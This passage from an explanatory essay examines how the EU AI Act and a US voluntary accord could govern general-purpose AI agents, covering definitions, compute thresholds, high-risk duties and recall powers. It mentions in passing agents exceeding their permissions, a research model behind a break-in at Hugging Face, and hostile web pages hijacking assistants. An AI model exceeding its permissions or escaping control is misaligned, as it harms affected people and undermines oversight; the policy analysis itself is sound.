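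A recall would partly justify his worry. It would apply to products sold to customers, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep using agents internally to write code and do research while everyone else went without. People could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and connect it to a browser themselves, and no company can switch off those copies. Some customers would do without an agent, but the more determined ones might move to agents with fewer safeguards.

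The argument is much weaker against smaller restrictions. If every agent needed a person's approval before submitting certain forms, a new company could comply about as easily as OpenAI. General agents may also concentrate power even without restrictions, because a handful of large companies sell the most popular ones, and each agent gets access to its users' email and money. Naam's comparison to the printing press also leaves out what worries people about these products. Unlike a press, an agent chooses many of its own steps, and some of those affect people who never bought one. His condition for changing his mind is also too demanding to settle this dispute, since false police tips and server break-ins would justify some rules even if extinction were impossible.

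### How the EU defines generality

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models, relying on a separate definition for each. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use intended by its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Authorities can look for this purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising.

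A model counts as a "general-purpose AI model", however the provider sells it, if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. That exception probably covers the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

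The definition doesn't say how much generality is significant. Commission guidelines from 2025 offer a rough test, which is whether the developer used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train the model and whether it can generate language, images or video. For the most advanced models, the Act adds a category with heavier duties, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

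$$C \approx 6NT,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens in the training data. Drexler's 500-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need $6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is over the line. Each of his 50-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, would need $3 \times 10^{23}$, so none of them would come near the presumption for systemic risk, however many a developer trained.

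The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it says the model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this. In its published answers on general-purpose models, the Commission lists "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as an example of systemic risk. It adds that a less advanced model may pose systemic risk through its reach or its scaffolding. Under the Act, the Commission can therefore consider what a developer builds around a model, even though the threshold measures only the model's training.

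El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that definitions based on purpose are ambiguous. If a language model translates messages on a social media site, its purpose could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token", and the model seems more or less general depending on the description. They also discuss a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as general once it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. They point out that, by that definition, the software behind Google's advertising would be more general than a language model.

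El-Mhamdi and colleagues' own definition counts the tasks that outside users can request, based on the list of functions a system offers. This works well for ordinary software but badly for agents. A browser agent may have only a few functions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, while the airline's agent has five. By that count the two are about equally general, although the browser agent can use almost any website and the airline's agent can only help with bookings. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some functions are more general than others. What each function can reach is a better measure of an agent's generality than the number of functions.

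### Duties that depend on a purpose

The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams and deciding who gets credit. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep detailed records and design the system so that people can oversee it. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these requirements also apply when a company builds a general-purpose system into a high-risk one.

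This is clear enough when a company builds a tool for recruiters. But suppose a manager in Lyon asks her browser assistant to rank 40 job applications. The assistant's developer has described it as a general helper and excluded hiring in the terms of use. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The manager might then have to document the design and testing of a system she can't inspect. She probably doesn't know that her request could have this effect.

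Making the developer responsible for every possible use has the opposite problem. The developer would have to meet the requirements for hiring, exams and credit before selling an assistant that people mostly use to book flights. As a middle course, the developer's software could recognise high-risk requests and refuse them unless the customer has a version that meets the requirements. That would again depend on the model's judgement, because ordinary code can't easily tell job applications from letters. The developer's advertising also matters. A company that promises an assistant for everything will have trouble claiming that it never intended anyone to use it for hiring.

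These rules wouldn't cover most of the harm in this dispute anyway, because booking a flight or filling in a public form isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The list classifies systems by the kind of decision they affect, but an agent doing such tasks causes harm through its access, which can be just as broad when the task is trivial.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, extended to August 2030 for systems that public authorities will use. AI inside products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, has until August 2028.

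El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that lobbying by companies with large models left some specialised models under tighter restrictions than general ones. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye surgeon. The comparison fits the manager in Lyon, whose general assistant reached the market without the checks a recruitment tool would need. Because of the delay, however, the recruitment tool has no high-risk duties either until the end of 2027, while the companies behind the most advanced general models must already assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

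### From an evaluation to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers, starting with the power to demand documents such as technical descriptions and summaries of training data.

The office can then evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this, after consultation with a board of national representatives, if the documents weren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, typically after a warning from its scientific panel. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

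The last power is the closest to Marcus's demand. *Article 93* allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its basic obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, and a recall also removes or disables it for existing ones. The article requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" only for requests to reduce a systemic risk. It sets no such condition for a recall, but a company would certainly go to court over a recall without an evaluation.

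"Request" sounds gentler than it is. A provider that ignores one risks a fine. With an annual worldwide turnover of $T$, the maximum is

$$\max(0.03\,T,\ \text{€15 million}),$$

so the percentage takes over once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If its agents earned it more than that each year, paying might look cheaper than obeying, although few companies would want an open fight with the regulator of such a large market.

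The power fits agents imperfectly because it applies to models. If the Commission recalled the model behind a browser assistant, it would also remove the chat version and every scoped agent that other companies had built on the model, including the airline's. Restricting the model's availability could be more precise, for instance by allowing its sale only without tools for submitting forms. A court may have to decide whether the article permits such specific conditions.

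The same article offers a better route. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. A provider might commit to having a person approve forms before its agents submit them on government websites, or to publishing how often its agents exceed their permissions. Such commitments would address the agents' behaviour without affecting the model's other uses.

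However, this route requires a systemic risk, which Article 3 defines as one that comes from the model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A weakness that lets one hostile web page hijack millions of assistants might qualify, but a single false tip to the police doesn't. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of loss of control that the Commission had in mind, but most of it came from an unreleased model, which couldn't be recalled because it was never on the market.

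A second route is to act against the product. Christoph reports that the Omnibus, as it stood in May 2026, gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's agents fit that description. An office that supervises both the model and the agent could act against the agent and leave the model on sale, which is closer to what Marcus is asking for.

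Enforcement will probably be slow. Christoph compares these powers with the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year, and it had more staff. He cites a report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Any recall would also apply only in the EU, so the Philadelphia police would have to rely on American law.

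On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives the government no power to demand access to a model or take one off the market. Marcus calls self-policing a "neutered" measure because it leaves decisions about releases to executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest. The auditors could still be useful if they publish how often agents exceed their permissions, since European regulators would need much the same figures to justify a restriction.
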